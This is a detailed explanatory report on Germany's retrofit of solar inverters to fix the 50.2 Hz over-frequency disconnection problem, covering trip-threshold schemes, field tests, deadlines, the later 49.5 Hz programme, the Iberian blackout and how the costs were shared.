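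Distribution operators also had to adapt the backup generators that supply a neighbourhood during repairs. VDE mentions a complex interaction between these generators and the solar plants but gives no details. Repair crews had probably relied on the old 50.2 Hz cutoff, because running a backup generator slightly above that frequency would have kept every solar plant in the neighbourhood switched off.

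Section 5 has a shorter list for medium-voltage plants: first the 2008 curve, then a fixed threshold between 51.05 and 51.50 Hz, then no duty. The operators' working list of inverters, *Wechselrichter-Liste für Verteilnetzbetreiber* (2014), goes further than the ordinance. It tells the distribution operator to apply the low-voltage remedy if the medium-voltage remedies would require a replacement or if the list has no medium-voltage entry for the inverter.

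### The power-frequency curve

An inverter with the curve records its output at the moment when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz. It then reduces its output by 40 per cent of that recorded value for each further hertz:

$$P(f) = P_M\,\bigl[1 - 0.4\,(f - 50.2)\bigr], \qquad 50.2 \le f < 51.5$$

Here f is the frequency in hertz and P_M is the recorded output. A plant producing 20 kW when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz would produce 18 kW at 50.45 Hz, 16 kW at 50.7 Hz and 13.6 kW at 51.0 Hz. At 51.5 Hz the inverter disconnects.

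The electricians' magazine *de* (2011) describes the new standard in these terms, and its diagram shows 48 per cent of the recorded output remaining at 51.5 Hz. This matches the formula, which gives a reduction of 52 per cent at 1.3 Hz above the starting point. The transmission code for German power stations leads to the same slope. *Frequenzstabilität* (2018), a study on the grid operators' information platform, describes it as a droop of 5 per cent, meaning that a frequency change of 5 per cent (2.5 Hz) changes output by 100 per cent, or 40 per cent per hertz.

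Because the reduction is based on recorded output rather than rated capacity, every plant cuts its output by the same proportion. If the reduction were 40 per cent of rated capacity per hertz, a plant producing 30 per cent of its capacity under cloud would reach zero at 50.95 Hz, while a plant in full sun would still be producing 70 per cent.

The two curves have the same slope but differ when the frequency falls again, according to *Analyse des realen Verhaltens einer heterogenen PV-Anlagenpopulation bei Überfrequenz-Situationen mithilfe eines Inselnetz-Feldversuchs* (Steinhart, Gratza and colleagues, 2018), a field study by two Bavarian universities and a distribution operator. An inverter following the 2011 standard moves up and down the curve with the frequency. One following the 2008 guideline stays at its largest reduction until the frequency falls below 50.05 Hz. If the frequency rose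 to 50.7 Hz and then dropped to 50.4 Hz, the 20 kW plant would return to 18.4 kW under the 2011 standard but stay at 16 kW under the 2008 guideline. Holding the reduction avoids feeding in more power while the grid still has a surplus, but it makes the plant less useful for fine control, which may be why the ordinance prefers the newer curve.

The 2011 standard also limits how fast power comes back. Below 50.2 Hz, an inverter may raise its output each minute by no more than 10 per cent of the plant's maximum, according to de. An inverter that disconnected at 51.5 Hz must first wait until the frequency has stayed between 47.5 and 50.05 Hz for at least a minute. A 9 GW fleet would then return at no more than 0.9 GW a minute, half the rate ENTSO-E proposed.

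Gradual reduction is now mandatory for solar plants in nearly all European countries, according to *Provision of frequency related services from PV systems* (2024), from the International Energy Agency's solar power programme (IEA PVPS).

### The staggered thresholds

For inverters that could not follow a curve, the ordinance lists the permitted thresholds. Which list applies depends on how finely the inverter's frequency setting can be adjusted:

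| Smallest adjustment of the inverter | Permitted low-voltage thresholds (Hz) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz or coarser | eight values, from 50.30 up to 51.00 in steps of 0.1 |
| Finer than 0.1 Hz | eight values, from 50.25 up to 50.95 in steps of 0.1 |

The lists interleave, so the fleet as a whole has sixteen thresholds, 0.05 Hz apart. The more adjustable inverters use the thresholds that the coarser ones cannot be set to.

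An inverter that has tripped may reconnect when the frequency is back at or below its own threshold, but only after a delay of at least 30 seconds, which is meant to prevent repeated switching. If the frequency falls slowly, the different thresholds also stagger the return, with plants set to 51.00 Hz reconnecting first and those set to 50.25 Hz last. But if it drops from 51.0 to 50.2 Hz within a few seconds, all the inverters begin their delay at almost the same time. The ordinance sets no upper limit for the delay, and Steinhart and colleagues point out that these inverters may return to full output without a gradual ramp.

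Staggering was a fallback for solar plants but the main remedy for the wind, hydroelectric, biomass and cogeneration plants that the ordinance covered from 2015. Section 11 requires transmission operators to give each of these plants an upper threshold above 50.20 Hz and no higher than 51.50 Hz, again spreading the capacity evenly over the range.

### Who chose the threshold for each inverter?

The ordinance requires the thresholds to be spread evenly over the total capacity of the affected plants in each control area, the part of the grid that one transmission operator balances. They are spread by capacity rather than by number of plants because a 90 kW plant affects the grid nine times as much as a 10 kW plant. Owners and electricians therefore could not choose the values themselves. The four transmission operators had to tell the distribution operators which remedy each inverter should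 get and, if it was a fixed threshold, what the value should be.

Distribution operators looked up the remedy for each type of inverter in the *Wechselrichter-Liste für Verteilnetzbetreiber*, a spreadsheet based on information from the manufacturers. They searched by maker and model, and for some models also by serial number, software version or year of manufacture. The matching row gave the remedy and any new threshold. Some SMA and Schüco inverters were hard to identify because they displayed a different name from the one on their nameplate, so the spreadsheet had an extra sheet matching the two names. If a model was definitely missing from the list, its owner had no duty to retrofit it. Some manufacturers' software set the threshold automatically, so the electrician did not enter the value from the list for those inverters.

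Assigning thresholds by inverter type puts too much capacity at one threshold if a single model accounts for more than a sixteenth of the total. The planners could avoid this by dividing a model's inverters by serial number, or by leaving the choice to the manufacturer's software. The mix of models may also differ between regions. The list's notes describe no column for the control area, so thresholds balanced across Germany would be balanced in each control area only if the models were similarly distributed. An even spread in each area is most useful when the grid splits, because each part then depends on its own plants.

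A simpler method would have been to let each device draw a threshold at random. Suppose 315,000 plants of equal size, 9 GW in all, each draw one of the sixteen values. The expected capacity at each threshold is 9,000/16, or 562.5 megawatts, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = 9{,}000\ \text{MW} \times \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{15}{16}}{315{,}000}} \approx 4\ \text{MW}$$

This is less than 1 per cent of the expected capacity. Real plants differ in size, which increases the variation, but there are so many that the spread would still be close to even. It would be about as even in every control area, and nobody would need to know how much capacity each model represented.

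Drawing a threshold at random for each model would work much less well. If 200 equally common models each drew a value, the standard deviation of the capacity at each threshold would be about 154 megawatts, or 27 per cent of the expected capacity. A simple random draw among models would therefore not be a safe way to achieve the "stochastic distribution by inverter type" described in the 2011 slides. Someone has to add up the capacity of each model and deliberately balance the total across the thresholds.

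The ordinance gives no reason for choosing central assignment. One reason may be that old inverters could not draw a random value themselves, so an electrician would have had to do it on site. Central assignment also makes checking easier, because an inspector can compare the value in the device with the list. After a random draw, any permitted value could be correct, so if a maker's software always drew the same number, the fault might go unnoticed until a disturbance.

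### How 9 GW would respond under each scheme

Suppose solar plants are producing 9 GW when the frequency starts to rise. The table compares the output lost or withheld if the whole fleet has the old setting, if its capacity is divided equally among sixteen thresholds, and if it follows the curve. It ignores delays and measurement errors.

| Frequency reached | Single threshold at 50.2 Hz | Sixteen staggered thresholds | Power-frequency curve |
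|---|---|---|---|
| 50.20 Hz | 9 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| 50.25 Hz | 9 GW | 0.6 GW | 0.2 GW |
| 50.45 Hz | 9 GW | 2.8 GW | 0.9 GW |
| 50.70 Hz | 9 GW | 5.6 GW | 1.8 GW |
| 51.00 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW | 2.9 GW |
| 51.50 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW | 9 GW |

At 50.45 Hz, the frequency has reached five of the sixteen thresholds, so the staggered fleet has lost 5/16 of its output, or about 2.8 GW. The curve reduces output by 40 per cent for each hertz above 50.2 Hz, so at this frequency the reduction is 10 per cent, or 0.9 GW. The staggered fleet's loss depends on how the capacity is divided between the coarse and fine settings. If every inverter had a coarse setting, only the plants set to 50.30 and 50.40 Hz would have tripped, and the loss would be 2.25 GW. If every inverter had a fine setting, three of eight groups would have tripped, and the loss would be about 3.4 GW.

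By 51.0 Hz, the staggered fleet has switched off completely, as the fleet with the old setting has. The plants on the curve still produce 6.1 GW. On average, the staggered thresholds remove about 11 GW per hertz and the curve removes 3.6 GW per hertz. Primary reserve provides 15 GW per hertz up to its limit.

The study expected a mixed fleet, with 3 to 4 GW on the curve and the rest on staggered thresholds. Its response would fall between those two cases, cutting output by 2.0 to 2.2 GW at 50.45 Hz and by 6.3 to 7.0 GW at 51.0 Hz.

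When the grid has too much power, a larger reduction in solar output can be better than a smaller one. Suppose the lightly loaded grid from the earlier worked example, with 220 GW of demand, has a lasting surplus of 6 GW. Primary reserve removes 3 GW, and demand rises by 4.4 GW for each hertz above 50 Hz. If the solar plants didn't reduce their output, the frequency would settle at 50.68 Hz.

With the old setting, losing 9 GW of solar output turns the 6 GW surplus into a 3 GW shortage. With the curve, the solar plants reduce their output by about 1 GW and the frequency settles at 50.47 Hz. With staggered thresholds, the groups at 50.25, 50.30 and 50.35 Hz trip, removing 1.7 GW, and the frequency falls back to about 50.30 Hz. The other thirteen groups stay connected because the frequency never reaches their thresholds. Each group that trips makes the next less likely to trip, whereas the old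 setting left the grid no time to respond between the first trip and the last.

The staggered fleet would not settle completely in this example. At 50.30 Hz, the frequency is below 50.35 Hz, so the group with that threshold may reconnect after its 30-second delay. Its power would push the frequency back above 50.35 Hz, and it would trip again. As long as the surplus lasted, more than half a gigawatt could switch on and off every half-minute or so. The delay slows this cycle but does not prevent it. Real inverters differ, so they would not all switch at the same moment, and operators should be able to end the surplus within minutes.

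The inverters on the curve still all disconnect at the same frequency, 51.5 Hz. They would still be producing 48 per cent of their recorded output at that point, so a 9 GW fleet would lose 4.3 GW at once, which is more than the reference incident. The frequency very seldom rises that high, but it reached 51.4 Hz in the north-eastern part of the grid in November 2006. Even with a surplus of generation that large, the loss could be too much.

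### What a field test found

Steinhart and colleagues tested real inverters on an isolated network in southern Germany. A hydroelectric plant controlled the network, which had 133 solar plants with a combined capacity of 1.47 megawatts and supplied about 400 households and small businesses. By switching electric heaters on or off to adjust the load, the researchers could hold the frequency at almost any value between 47.5 and 52 Hz, which nobody could do on the public grid.

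The old plants with the 50.2 Hz setting disconnected over about two seconds, removing 190 kW in total, and some tripped before the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. In an earlier test, one such plant had always tripped at 50.15 Hz. These results support ENTSO-E's expectation that the disconnections would be somewhat spread out when the frequency rose slowly. A two-second spread would still have done little to help the European grid, because primary reserve takes longer than that to respond.

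A retrofitted plant tripped at its new threshold of 50.75 Hz, as intended, and reconnected 83 seconds after the frequency had fallen below that threshold. In another measurement, two retrofitted plants with the same threshold waited 72 and 82 seconds. All these delays were well above the required 30 seconds. Because the delays differed and each plant took longer to return to full output than to switch off, the fleet came back gradually rather than all at once, although the rules do not require this of plants with fixed thresholds. The return was less of a danger to the isolated network than the researchers had expected.

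Plants on the 2011 curve lowered their output as the frequency rose and raised it as the frequency fell. The test could not confirm the rate of 40 per cent per hertz, because sunshine and household demand kept changing and the researchers did not know what output each inverter had recorded at 50.2 Hz.

They also could not predict how every plant would behave, because the records of inverter models and trip thresholds were too incomplete for up to a quarter of the installed capacity. The records were least complete for plants below 10 kW, most of which the ordinance did not cover. The test is good evidence that the new settings can work, but it involved few retrofitted plants, all in one district, so it is weak evidence of how well electricians applied the settings across the country.

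### The missing response time

The table of losses leaves out the time inverters take to measure the frequency and switch off, during which the frequency keeps changing. The ordinance's section on fixed thresholds sets the frequency and the minimum delay before reconnection, but no time limit for disconnecting. The old low-voltage standard required disconnection within 0.2 seconds. That limit presumably still applied, since the retrofit changed only the frequency at which these inverters tripped, and Döring and colleagues assumed a similar value of 0.19 seconds in their simulation study.

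*Frequenzstabilität* (2018) criticised a related gap in the general grid rules, which required generators to reduce output at high frequency but did not specify how quickly. The study focused on wind turbines and did not examine solar plants with staggered thresholds. It simulated a section of grid that had split off with a surplus equal to 15 per cent of its demand, which makes the frequency rise at 1 Hz per second. When wind turbines waited half a second before reducing their output, the frequency first rose too far and then fell too far. A delay of 0.1 seconds prevented both. With a surplus of 30 per cent, the frequency stayed just below 51.5 Hz, but only if every wind turbine and other inverter-based generator responded that quickly, and existing wind turbines were much slower.

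The study's simulations of load shedding are the closest comparison for staggered thresholds, because load shedding also works in fixed steps. The simulated relays disconnected a block of 5 per cent of demand at each of ten frequencies, 0.1 Hz apart, and took 0.15 seconds to act. For a shortage of 20 per cent, they disconnected the four blocks needed. For a shortage of 30 per cent, the frequency passed the seventh threshold before the earlier disconnections had taken effect, so the relays disconnected seven blocks instead of six and the frequency then rose too far.

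The same thing should happen in reverse with solar plants, although the study does not draw this conclusion. If the frequency rises at 0.1 Hz per second, it moves by only 0.02 Hz during a delay of 0.19 seconds, which is less than the gap between two thresholds. At 1 Hz per second, it moves by 0.19 Hz and passes almost four thresholds, which cover about 2.1 GW of a 9 GW fleet. Those plants will disconnect even if the earlier ones have already removed enough power. At 2 Hz per second, about 4.3 GW will disconnect in this way. Such rapid rises are likely only after the grid has split, when each part contains only some of the plants. However, that is also when the frequency is most likely to reach these thresholds.

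IEA PVPS reports that solar inverters respond to high frequency much faster than steam or cogeneration plants do. Delay still affects inverters on the curve, but those following the 2011 standard can raise their output again as soon as the frequency falls. An inverter that has tripped unnecessarily at a fixed threshold stays off for at least 30 seconds, several times longer than the frequency took to collapse towards load shedding in the worked examples.

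## How was the retrofit carried out, and did it work?

Electricians changed the settings of several hundred thousand solar plants, usually by visiting each one and working through a menu on its inverters. They had finished only about half by August 2014, four months before the last deadline. The work was complete by the end of 2018, and the German solar output that could still disconnect together at 50.2 Hz had fallen to between a quarter and a third of its former level, close to ENTSO-E's limit.

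### One plant's path through the programme

This example uses an invented 29 kW plant, about the average size in the programme, which started up on a barn roof in late 2009 with several Fronius IG Plus inverters. Its settings and most of the retrofit steps come from Fronius training slides.

The distribution operator first sent owners a letter and a questionnaire about their inverters. Owners had four weeks to return the questionnaire, and could name an electrician only within that time. Those who failed to cooperate in time risked losing their feed-in tariff.

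The distribution operator then looked up each inverter in the national list, the *Wechselrichter-Liste für Verteilnetzbetreiber*. For an IG Plus of this age, the operator needed the serial number as well as the type name. In a Fronius serial number, the first two digits minus 11 give the year of manufacture, and the next two give the calendar week. An inverter with a number beginning 2020 came from week 20 of 2009, and its new trip threshold was 50.30 Hz. One beginning 2040 came from week 40, and its threshold was 50.70 Hz. The planners evidently split common models by serial number, so two inverters of the same model on the same wall needed different values if the installer had used stock from both halves of the year.

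Most of the older Fronius inverters got lower thresholds, so the oldest would switch off first. The thresholds ran from 50.30 Hz for inverters made up to 2003 to 50.80 or 50.90 Hz for those made in 2010. All of them are whole tenths of a hertz, which the ordinance reserved for inverters that could only be set coarsely. Yet one series had factory settings of 50.16 and 50.49 Hz, which suggests that an electrician could adjust it to a hundredth of a hertz. If so, that series should have used the ordinance's list for finer settings, and the fleet's thresholds were spread a little less finely than the ordinance intended.

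Next, the distribution operator commissioned an electrician, who had to be on an operator's register of installers or work for an inverter maker. An electrician who worked without the operator's order was not entitled to payment. The operator notified the owner in writing four weeks before the visit. Until a week before the appointment, the owner could ask for another date, no more than three weeks after the original one.

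On site, the electrician opened a protected menu on each inverter, using an access code requested at a training seminar, and typed in the new threshold without opening the casing. The job was easier to get wrong on some models. The older Fronius IG had two upper frequency limits in separate menus, factory-set to 50.49 Hz and 50.16 Hz. An electrician who raised only the first would have left the inverter tripping at 50.16 Hz. The IG TL series needed new software from a USB stick, and the electrician then had to select the country setting for the 2011 standard.

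The electrician documented the work and billed the distribution operator. The distribution operator reported to the transmission operator, which reported to the economics ministry and the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator. Fronius's instructions for setting a new threshold end when the electrician confirms the value, without a test of the frequency at which the inverter then trips. The reports therefore recorded the values electricians had entered.

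### Why someone had to visit, and how identification could fail

The trip threshold was stored in the inverter, and Fronius's procedures all required someone to be there in person to change it. The inverter list shows which tools each model needed, such as a laptop or a USB cable. For some models, only the manufacturer's staff could do the work, and the list shows whether they could do it on site or needed the inverter sent back to the factory. Remote control was rarely an alternative. As late as 2018, according to Döring and colleagues, operators could not remotely control most of the German capacity that still had a critical setting.

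Before sending anyone out, the distribution operator had to know exactly which inverters a plant contained, and it relied on the owner to report them. The owner of an SMA or Schüco inverter might copy the misleading "channel name" from its display onto the questionnaire, and the main list did not include these names. The list had an extra sheet of channel names, which operators were meant to check if they received several unfamiliar SMA or Schüco entries. An operator who received only one could easily have assumed that the model was missing from the list and exempted the plant by mistake, although no source gives a count of such cases.

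The list kept changing. According to the July 2014 version, issued two years into the programme, the remedy for some inverters, or the qualification an electrician needed, might change again. Operators had to use the latest version for new orders but did not have to revise orders already placed. Two identical inverters could end up with different settings because an electrician had visited one earlier than the other.

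For each plant from the transitional months of 2011 that followed the transitional rule, the transmission operators wanted to know whether it had a power-frequency curve or a higher fixed threshold. For most models the manufacturer could not tell them, so the distribution operator had to ask the owner for the plant's certificate.

Simplified instructions risked replacing the old shared threshold with a new one. Stadtwerke Flensburg's *Technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), a two-page summary by a municipal utility, gives a single fallback threshold of 50.55 Hz for low-voltage inverters that could not follow a curve, or 50.60 Hz for those with coarse settings. Taken literally, it would have had this effect on such plants in Flensburg. The summary dates from the week the ordinance came into force, and the national list, which had separate values for each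 model, should have overridden it.

### Deadlines and delay

The deadline depended on the size of the plant, as Stadtwerke Flensburg and Fronius both set out:

| Plant size | Low-voltage plants covered, by start-up date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 kW | May 2001 to December 2011 | 31 August 2013 |
| Over 30 and up to 100 kW | September 2005 to December 2011 | 31 May 2014 |
| Over 10 and up to 30 kW | September 2005 to December 2011 | 31 December 2014 |

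The same deadlines applied to medium-voltage plants above 30 kW. Electricians could work on plants of any size from the start, but the staggered deadlines gave priority to the large ones. This made sense because one visit to a 100 kW plant secured as much capacity as ten visits to 10 kW plants.

The timetable was probably too tight from the beginning. *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011) described a plan, dating from September 2011, to refit about 315,000 plants between 2012 and 2014. The ordinance came into force in late July 2012, which left 29 months. Refitting 315,000 plants in that time meant completing almost 10,900 a month, near the top of the range of 8,500 to 11,000 that the 2011 study had assumed. Refitting the 400,000 plants that Döring counted once the ordinance was in force meant completing about 13,800 a month.

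Citing Germany's Renewable Energies Agency, pv magazine reported in August 2014 that about half of some 400,000 plants had their new settings. The 90,000 or so plants between 30 and 100 kW should all have been finished by May. The agency blamed the delay on the number of parties that had to work together: network operators, plant owners, installers and inverter makers.

Half of 400,000 plants in 25 months is an average of 8,000 a month, only slightly below the planned range. The first months must have been spent largely on letters, questionnaires and orders. If full-scale visits began at the start of 2013, electricians completed about 10,000 a month from then on. The late start and the larger number of plants therefore seem to have contributed more to the delay than slow work on site.

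At 8,000 a month, the second half would have taken until about September 2016. In December 2014, ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to finish by the end of 2015, or possibly a year later. Döring and colleagues confirm that the 50.2 Hz retrofit was complete by the end of 2018, but do not give an exact finishing date or a final count of plants. They estimate that each of Germany's two retrofit programmes took at least six years, apparently including time to settle the rules, divide the costs and plan the work. If the six years began with the first joint work in 2010, the retrofit finished in 2016 at the earliest.

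### What remained in 2018

Plants up to 10 kW were legally allowed to keep the old setting, as were inverters that would have needed replacing. According to NS Energy, the 2011 study proposed a minimum plant size to keep the programme cost-effective. Visiting a family house takes about as much organising as visiting a barn, but retrofits much less capacity.

ENTSO-E recommended dividing its 4.5 GW allowance among the countries of the continental grid in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any retrofit, so that countries that had already acted would not be at a disadvantage. Germany's share was 3.16 GW, or 70 per cent. Döring and colleagues list seven other countries, whose shares add up to the remaining 1.34 GW.

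Döring and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, between 2.65 and 3.35 GW of low-voltage output in Germany could still disconnect at 50.2 Hz. The estimate is a range because, even after years of letters, visits and reports, nobody had valid information about the settings of some plants. The lower figure is 0.5 GW below this limit and the upper figure is 0.2 GW above it, so the researchers could not determine whether Germany met it.

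Before the retrofit, Germany had 14.5 GW of solar capacity with the old setting, which would produce at most 10.9 GW using ENTSO-E's maximum output of 75 per cent of capacity. By either estimate, the programme removed most of the danger, and an excess of 0.2 GW would matter little by itself. Döring and colleagues called the German retrofit successful and saw no need for further national action at this threshold. They did recommend that network operators regularly spot-check both the plants that had kept the old setting and those where it had supposedly been changed.

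Across the continental grid, however, about 12 GW of capacity would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz, twice the installed capacity of about 6 GW that ENTSO-E considered tolerable. Only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofits, while Portugal had begun with a first 900 MW. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out. Manufacturers put an inverter's life at 10 to 20 years, so the researchers expected the problem to shrink steadily between 2020 and 2030.

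In the meantime, ENTSO-E was introducing a stopgap that didn't require changing the inverters. Transmission operators in countries without a retrofit would together hold about 750 MW of extra reserve during daylight hours, from 9:00 to 18:00 in summer and from 10:00 to 14:00 in winter. They would use it if the frequency stayed 0.1 Hz too high for ten minutes, or 0.05 Hz too high for twenty. This would lower the frequency by only about 0.03 Hz, but a failed 2 GW export link would then be less likely to push it up to 50.2 Hz.

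### Did real plants behave as the records predicted?

Steinhart and colleagues, including researchers from the Technical University of Munich, ran an isolated-grid experiment that offers a small independent check. Before the test, they used each plant's start-up date, size and voltage level to work out which rule it should follow. They then compared these predictions with what the plants did.

The network as a whole responded much as expected, but some plants did not. The clearest example was two plants of about 100 kW each that, according to the records, should have followed the 2008 medium-voltage curve. One switched off at 50.2 Hz, following the rules in force in 2006, and the other followed the 2011 low-voltage curve.

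The dates of the rules suggest a possible reason for the first plant's behaviour, which Steinhart and colleagues do not explain. They assign medium-voltage plants to the 2008 curve from January 2009, and the ordinance covered only those that had started up before then. Fronius, however, dates the actual use of the curve to June 2010. A medium-voltage plant built in the seventeen months between could therefore have the old setting but be recorded as using the curve, and so never receive a retrofit order. One plant cannot show how common this was, but this one had a capacity of 100 kW, ten times that of the largest plants exempted by the low-voltage rules.

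The experiment also showed that the thresholds could be unevenly spread within a single district. If all the plants had followed the curve, output would have dropped by 40 per cent per hertz. Instead, it fell by 98 per cent per hertz between 50.2 and 51.0 Hz, where the fixed thresholds lay, and by only 16 per cent per hertz from there to 51.5 Hz. The ordinance allowed this because it required an even spread only across a whole control area. As a result, a small part of the grid running on its own may not respond smoothly.

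The gradual return of the plants with fixed thresholds, which took about 70 seconds in total, was more encouraging. In a simulation, a 7-second ramp, like that of a single plant, cut the largest frequency deviation by 27 per cent compared with 900 kW returning all at once, and a 70-second ramp cut it by 92 per cent. Only the 70-second ramp kept the frequency below 50.2 Hz, the level at which the old plants would trip again. A fleet of one model with one delay might not have had this protection.

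### The second programme: 49.5 Hz

The second programme dealt with the other small generators, many of which disconnected at 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power. NS Energy reports that a study of this problem was commissioned in 2012. The amended ordinance (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, 2012) covers cogeneration plants and plants that use renewable energy or mine gas.

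Döring and colleagues give the size of both programmes:

| | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | solar | wind, cogeneration, biomass, hydroelectric |
| Start | 2012 | 2015 |
| Number of plants | about 500,000 | about 19,600 |
| Capacity | about 14.5 GW | about 47.6 GW |
| Average size (calculated) | 29 kW | 2.4 megawatts |

The second programme covered more than three times as much capacity as the first, with one twenty-fifth as many plants. It also gave owners more of the work. They had to prove that their plants complied, whereas in the first programme the distribution operator had to arrange the retrofit and owners had to allow it.

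BDEW's *Fristen gemäß Systemstabilitätsverordnung* charts the deadlines. The transmission operator had four weeks after receiving the contact details to set the upper and lower thresholds, between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. The operator of the network the plant was connected to then had ten weeks to send the owner a written demand. The owner had six weeks to confirm receipt and twelve months to submit proof, or eighteen in certain cases. Asking for an exemption paused the deadline while the transmission operator examined the request, which could take up to nine months.

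By the end of 2018, the operators had dealt with more than 46.9 of the 47.6 GW. At least 140 MW of that, about 0.3 per cent, still had a critical setting because it could not be fully retrofitted. Very small plants outside the programme added about 700 MW. Döring and colleagues put the worst-case total at 1.2 GW, just below Germany's limit of about 1.3 GW for low frequency, and expected the work to finish in 2019.

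The second programme left a much smaller share of its capacity uncorrected than the first. Plant size probably explains much of the difference. The owner of a 2.4 megawatt plant is usually a business with technical staff or a maintenance contract, and an operator can follow up 19,600 owners more easily than half a million. The duty to submit proof may also have helped, since an owner who sent nothing had then missed a deadline.

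Even so, the retrofit did little to protect Germany from a shortage of power. Döring and colleagues simulated the effect of finishing the programmes then planned or under way in Germany, Switzerland and Portugal, which together would correct about 4 GW at 49.5 Hz. The number of hours in which a 3 GW loss would lead to load shedding barely changed. Retrofitting another 3 GW that disconnected between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz would have removed the danger in every hour, but all of those plants were in other countries. The whole grid shares one frequency, so a German household could still lose its supply because of settings that no German authority could change.

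Döring and colleagues advised the government to repeal the ordinance during 2019, once the work was done. The government apparently did not, since the official text refers to a law of December 2023.

### Claims about solar plants in 2025

After parliament reformed the energy law in January 2025, the solar industry association BSW argued that Germany had taken the precautions needed to prevent blackouts on sunny days with low demand. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability even at peak feed-in times* reports this argument and quotes Bernd Engel, a grid specialist at the Technical University of Braunschweig, as saying that inverters throttle their output continuously as the frequency rises. The article also describes solar plants switching off in stages at different frequencies.

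Both descriptions are correct, but for different plants. New plants follow a curve, while many retrofitted ones have fixed thresholds. Neither description fits the small plants that kept the 50.2 Hz setting. The article says gradual reduction has already helped to stabilise the frequency in real incidents, but it doesn't name any of them, and BSW has an obvious interest in the claim. It also mentions that distribution operators have a new duty to check regularly whether they can control solar plants. This checks the control link and would not necessarily find an inverter with the wrong trip threshold.

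*Systemstabilität im Umbruch* (Griepentrog, Hanson and Knodt, 2025), a paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt, is more guarded. It says the newer standards, including the gradual reduction in output above 50.2 Hz, have helped keep the grid stable, but that the inverters now on the grid do not yet meet all the requirements for stable frequency and voltage. It adds that modern inverters with a little storage could meet them.

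### The Iberian blackout

Voltage settings can also make many plants trip together, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 showed. Investigators were still looking for the cause when Griepentrog and colleagues wrote in May, but the Spanish government's report in June and the factual report by ENTSO-E's expert panel in October both found that excessive voltage played the central part. Generators in southern Spain disconnected, which raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect. Spain and Portugal then lost their connection to the rest of the continental grid, and load shedding could not stop the collapse.

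The voltage rose because many generators also absorb reactive power, the part of electrical power that swings back and forth in the grid without delivering energy. Absorbing it holds the voltage down, and this effect is lost when the generators disconnect. Each disconnection in Spain therefore made the original fault worse from the start. The cascade feared in Germany was different, because the first few gigawatts to disconnect at 50.2 Hz would have corrected the surplus, and the danger was that too much would disconnect.

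Voltage also differs from place to place, whereas frequency is the same across the continent. A shared voltage limit therefore trips plants in one region first, and others only if the disturbance spreads. This gives operators a chance to contain the fault locally, but it also makes the danger harder to calculate, because the result depends on how much capacity shares the limit, where the plants are, and what nearby lines and generators are doing at that moment. Germany's retrofit did not address this risk because the ordinance covered only frequency disturbances.

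## Who paid for the retrofit, and was that fair?

Electricity customers paid almost the whole cost of the solar retrofit. Distribution operators organised the work and paid the electricians, then recovered half the money through network charges and half through the renewables levy, the surcharge on electricity bills that financed renewable energy. Plant owners normally paid nothing. The state of Saxony objected that owners should pay for everything, and in 2015 the government made owners contribute when it extended the retrofit to wind, biomass, hydroelectric and cogeneration plants.

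### What the work was expected to cost

The experts behind the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* estimated in 2011 that refitting the solar plants would cost 65 to 175 million euros. Adapting the distribution operators' backup generators would add up to about 2 million. They had no figure yet for the administrative costs of the distribution operators and inverter makers. Dividing the estimate by the 315,000 plants and 9 GW that they wanted to refit gives these averages:

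| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 65 million euros | 175 million euros |
| Per plant | about 200 euros | about 560 euros |
| Per kilowatt | about 7 euros | about 19 euros |

The cost per kilowatt was much higher for small plants. A 400-euro visit works out at 36 euros per kilowatt for an 11 kW plant and 4 euros per kilowatt for a 100 kW plant.

Döring gives a cost of 175 million euros plus administration and a count of 400,000 plants, but the 175 million corresponds to the study's smaller count of plants. At 200 to 560 euros each, retrofitting 400,000 plants would cost roughly 80 to 220 million euros, and retrofitting the 500,000 that Döring and colleagues counted in 2018 would cost 100 to 280 million. In July 2012, BDEW expected a "three-digit million" sum, which fits either count.

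These figures are all forecasts or calculations from forecasts, and the actual cost may have been different. They can be checked against the renewables levy, which was to cover half of the necessary costs. Twice the amount that passed through the levy for the retrofit should be close to the total.

Each household paid very little. If the programme cost 280 million euros over three years, and customers shared this evenly over 500 terawatt-hours of consumption a year, roughly what Germany used, each kilowatt-hour would cost about 0.02 cents more. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about 65 cents a year.

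### How the money reached the electricians

The distribution operator paid the electrician's bill first. Under an amendment to the Renewable Energy Sources Act that the governing parties proposed in March 2012, it could then claim half from its transmission operator (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechtsrahmens für Strom aus solarer Strahlungsenergie*, 2012). The four transmission operators would split these payments so that none carried more than an average share, and recover them through the levy. The distribution operator could add the other half to the network charges its customers pay.

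Customers across the whole country paid half the cost through the levy. The other half was recovered through network charges, which differ between distribution operators, so it fell on customers who lived near the plants. For example, at 400 euros per plant, a rural operator with 2,000 affected plants and 40,000 customers would have a total cost of 800,000 euros, and the local half would come to 10 euros per customer. For a city operator with 100 plants and 200,000 customers, the local half would be 20,000 euros, or 10 cents per customer. Both groups gained the same protection because the whole grid runs at one frequency.

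The levy was also uneven. According to the bill, railways and electricity-intensive manufacturers remained largely exempt from it. They contributed to the retrofit mainly through network charges, although a blackout would have hurt them as much as anyone.

The bill's drafters called the extra cost to customers minor. They added that the bill's cuts to the feed-in tariff for new solar plants would counteract the rise in the levy. That was true of the bill as a whole but irrelevant to who should pay for the retrofit, because parliament could have cut the tariff without charging customers for the retrofit.

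#### The gap for small distribution operators

The government's draft of the ordinance would have left many small distribution operators unable to recover the network half of the cost. German regulators cap each operator's annual revenue for several years at a time, based on its costs in an earlier year. The caps for the next period were based on 2011, before any retrofit work had begun, so they would not have included the cost. The draft let operators add it through a special procedure, but only if they were under the standard form of regulation. Small operators could choose a simplified form, and those that did could not use the procedure.

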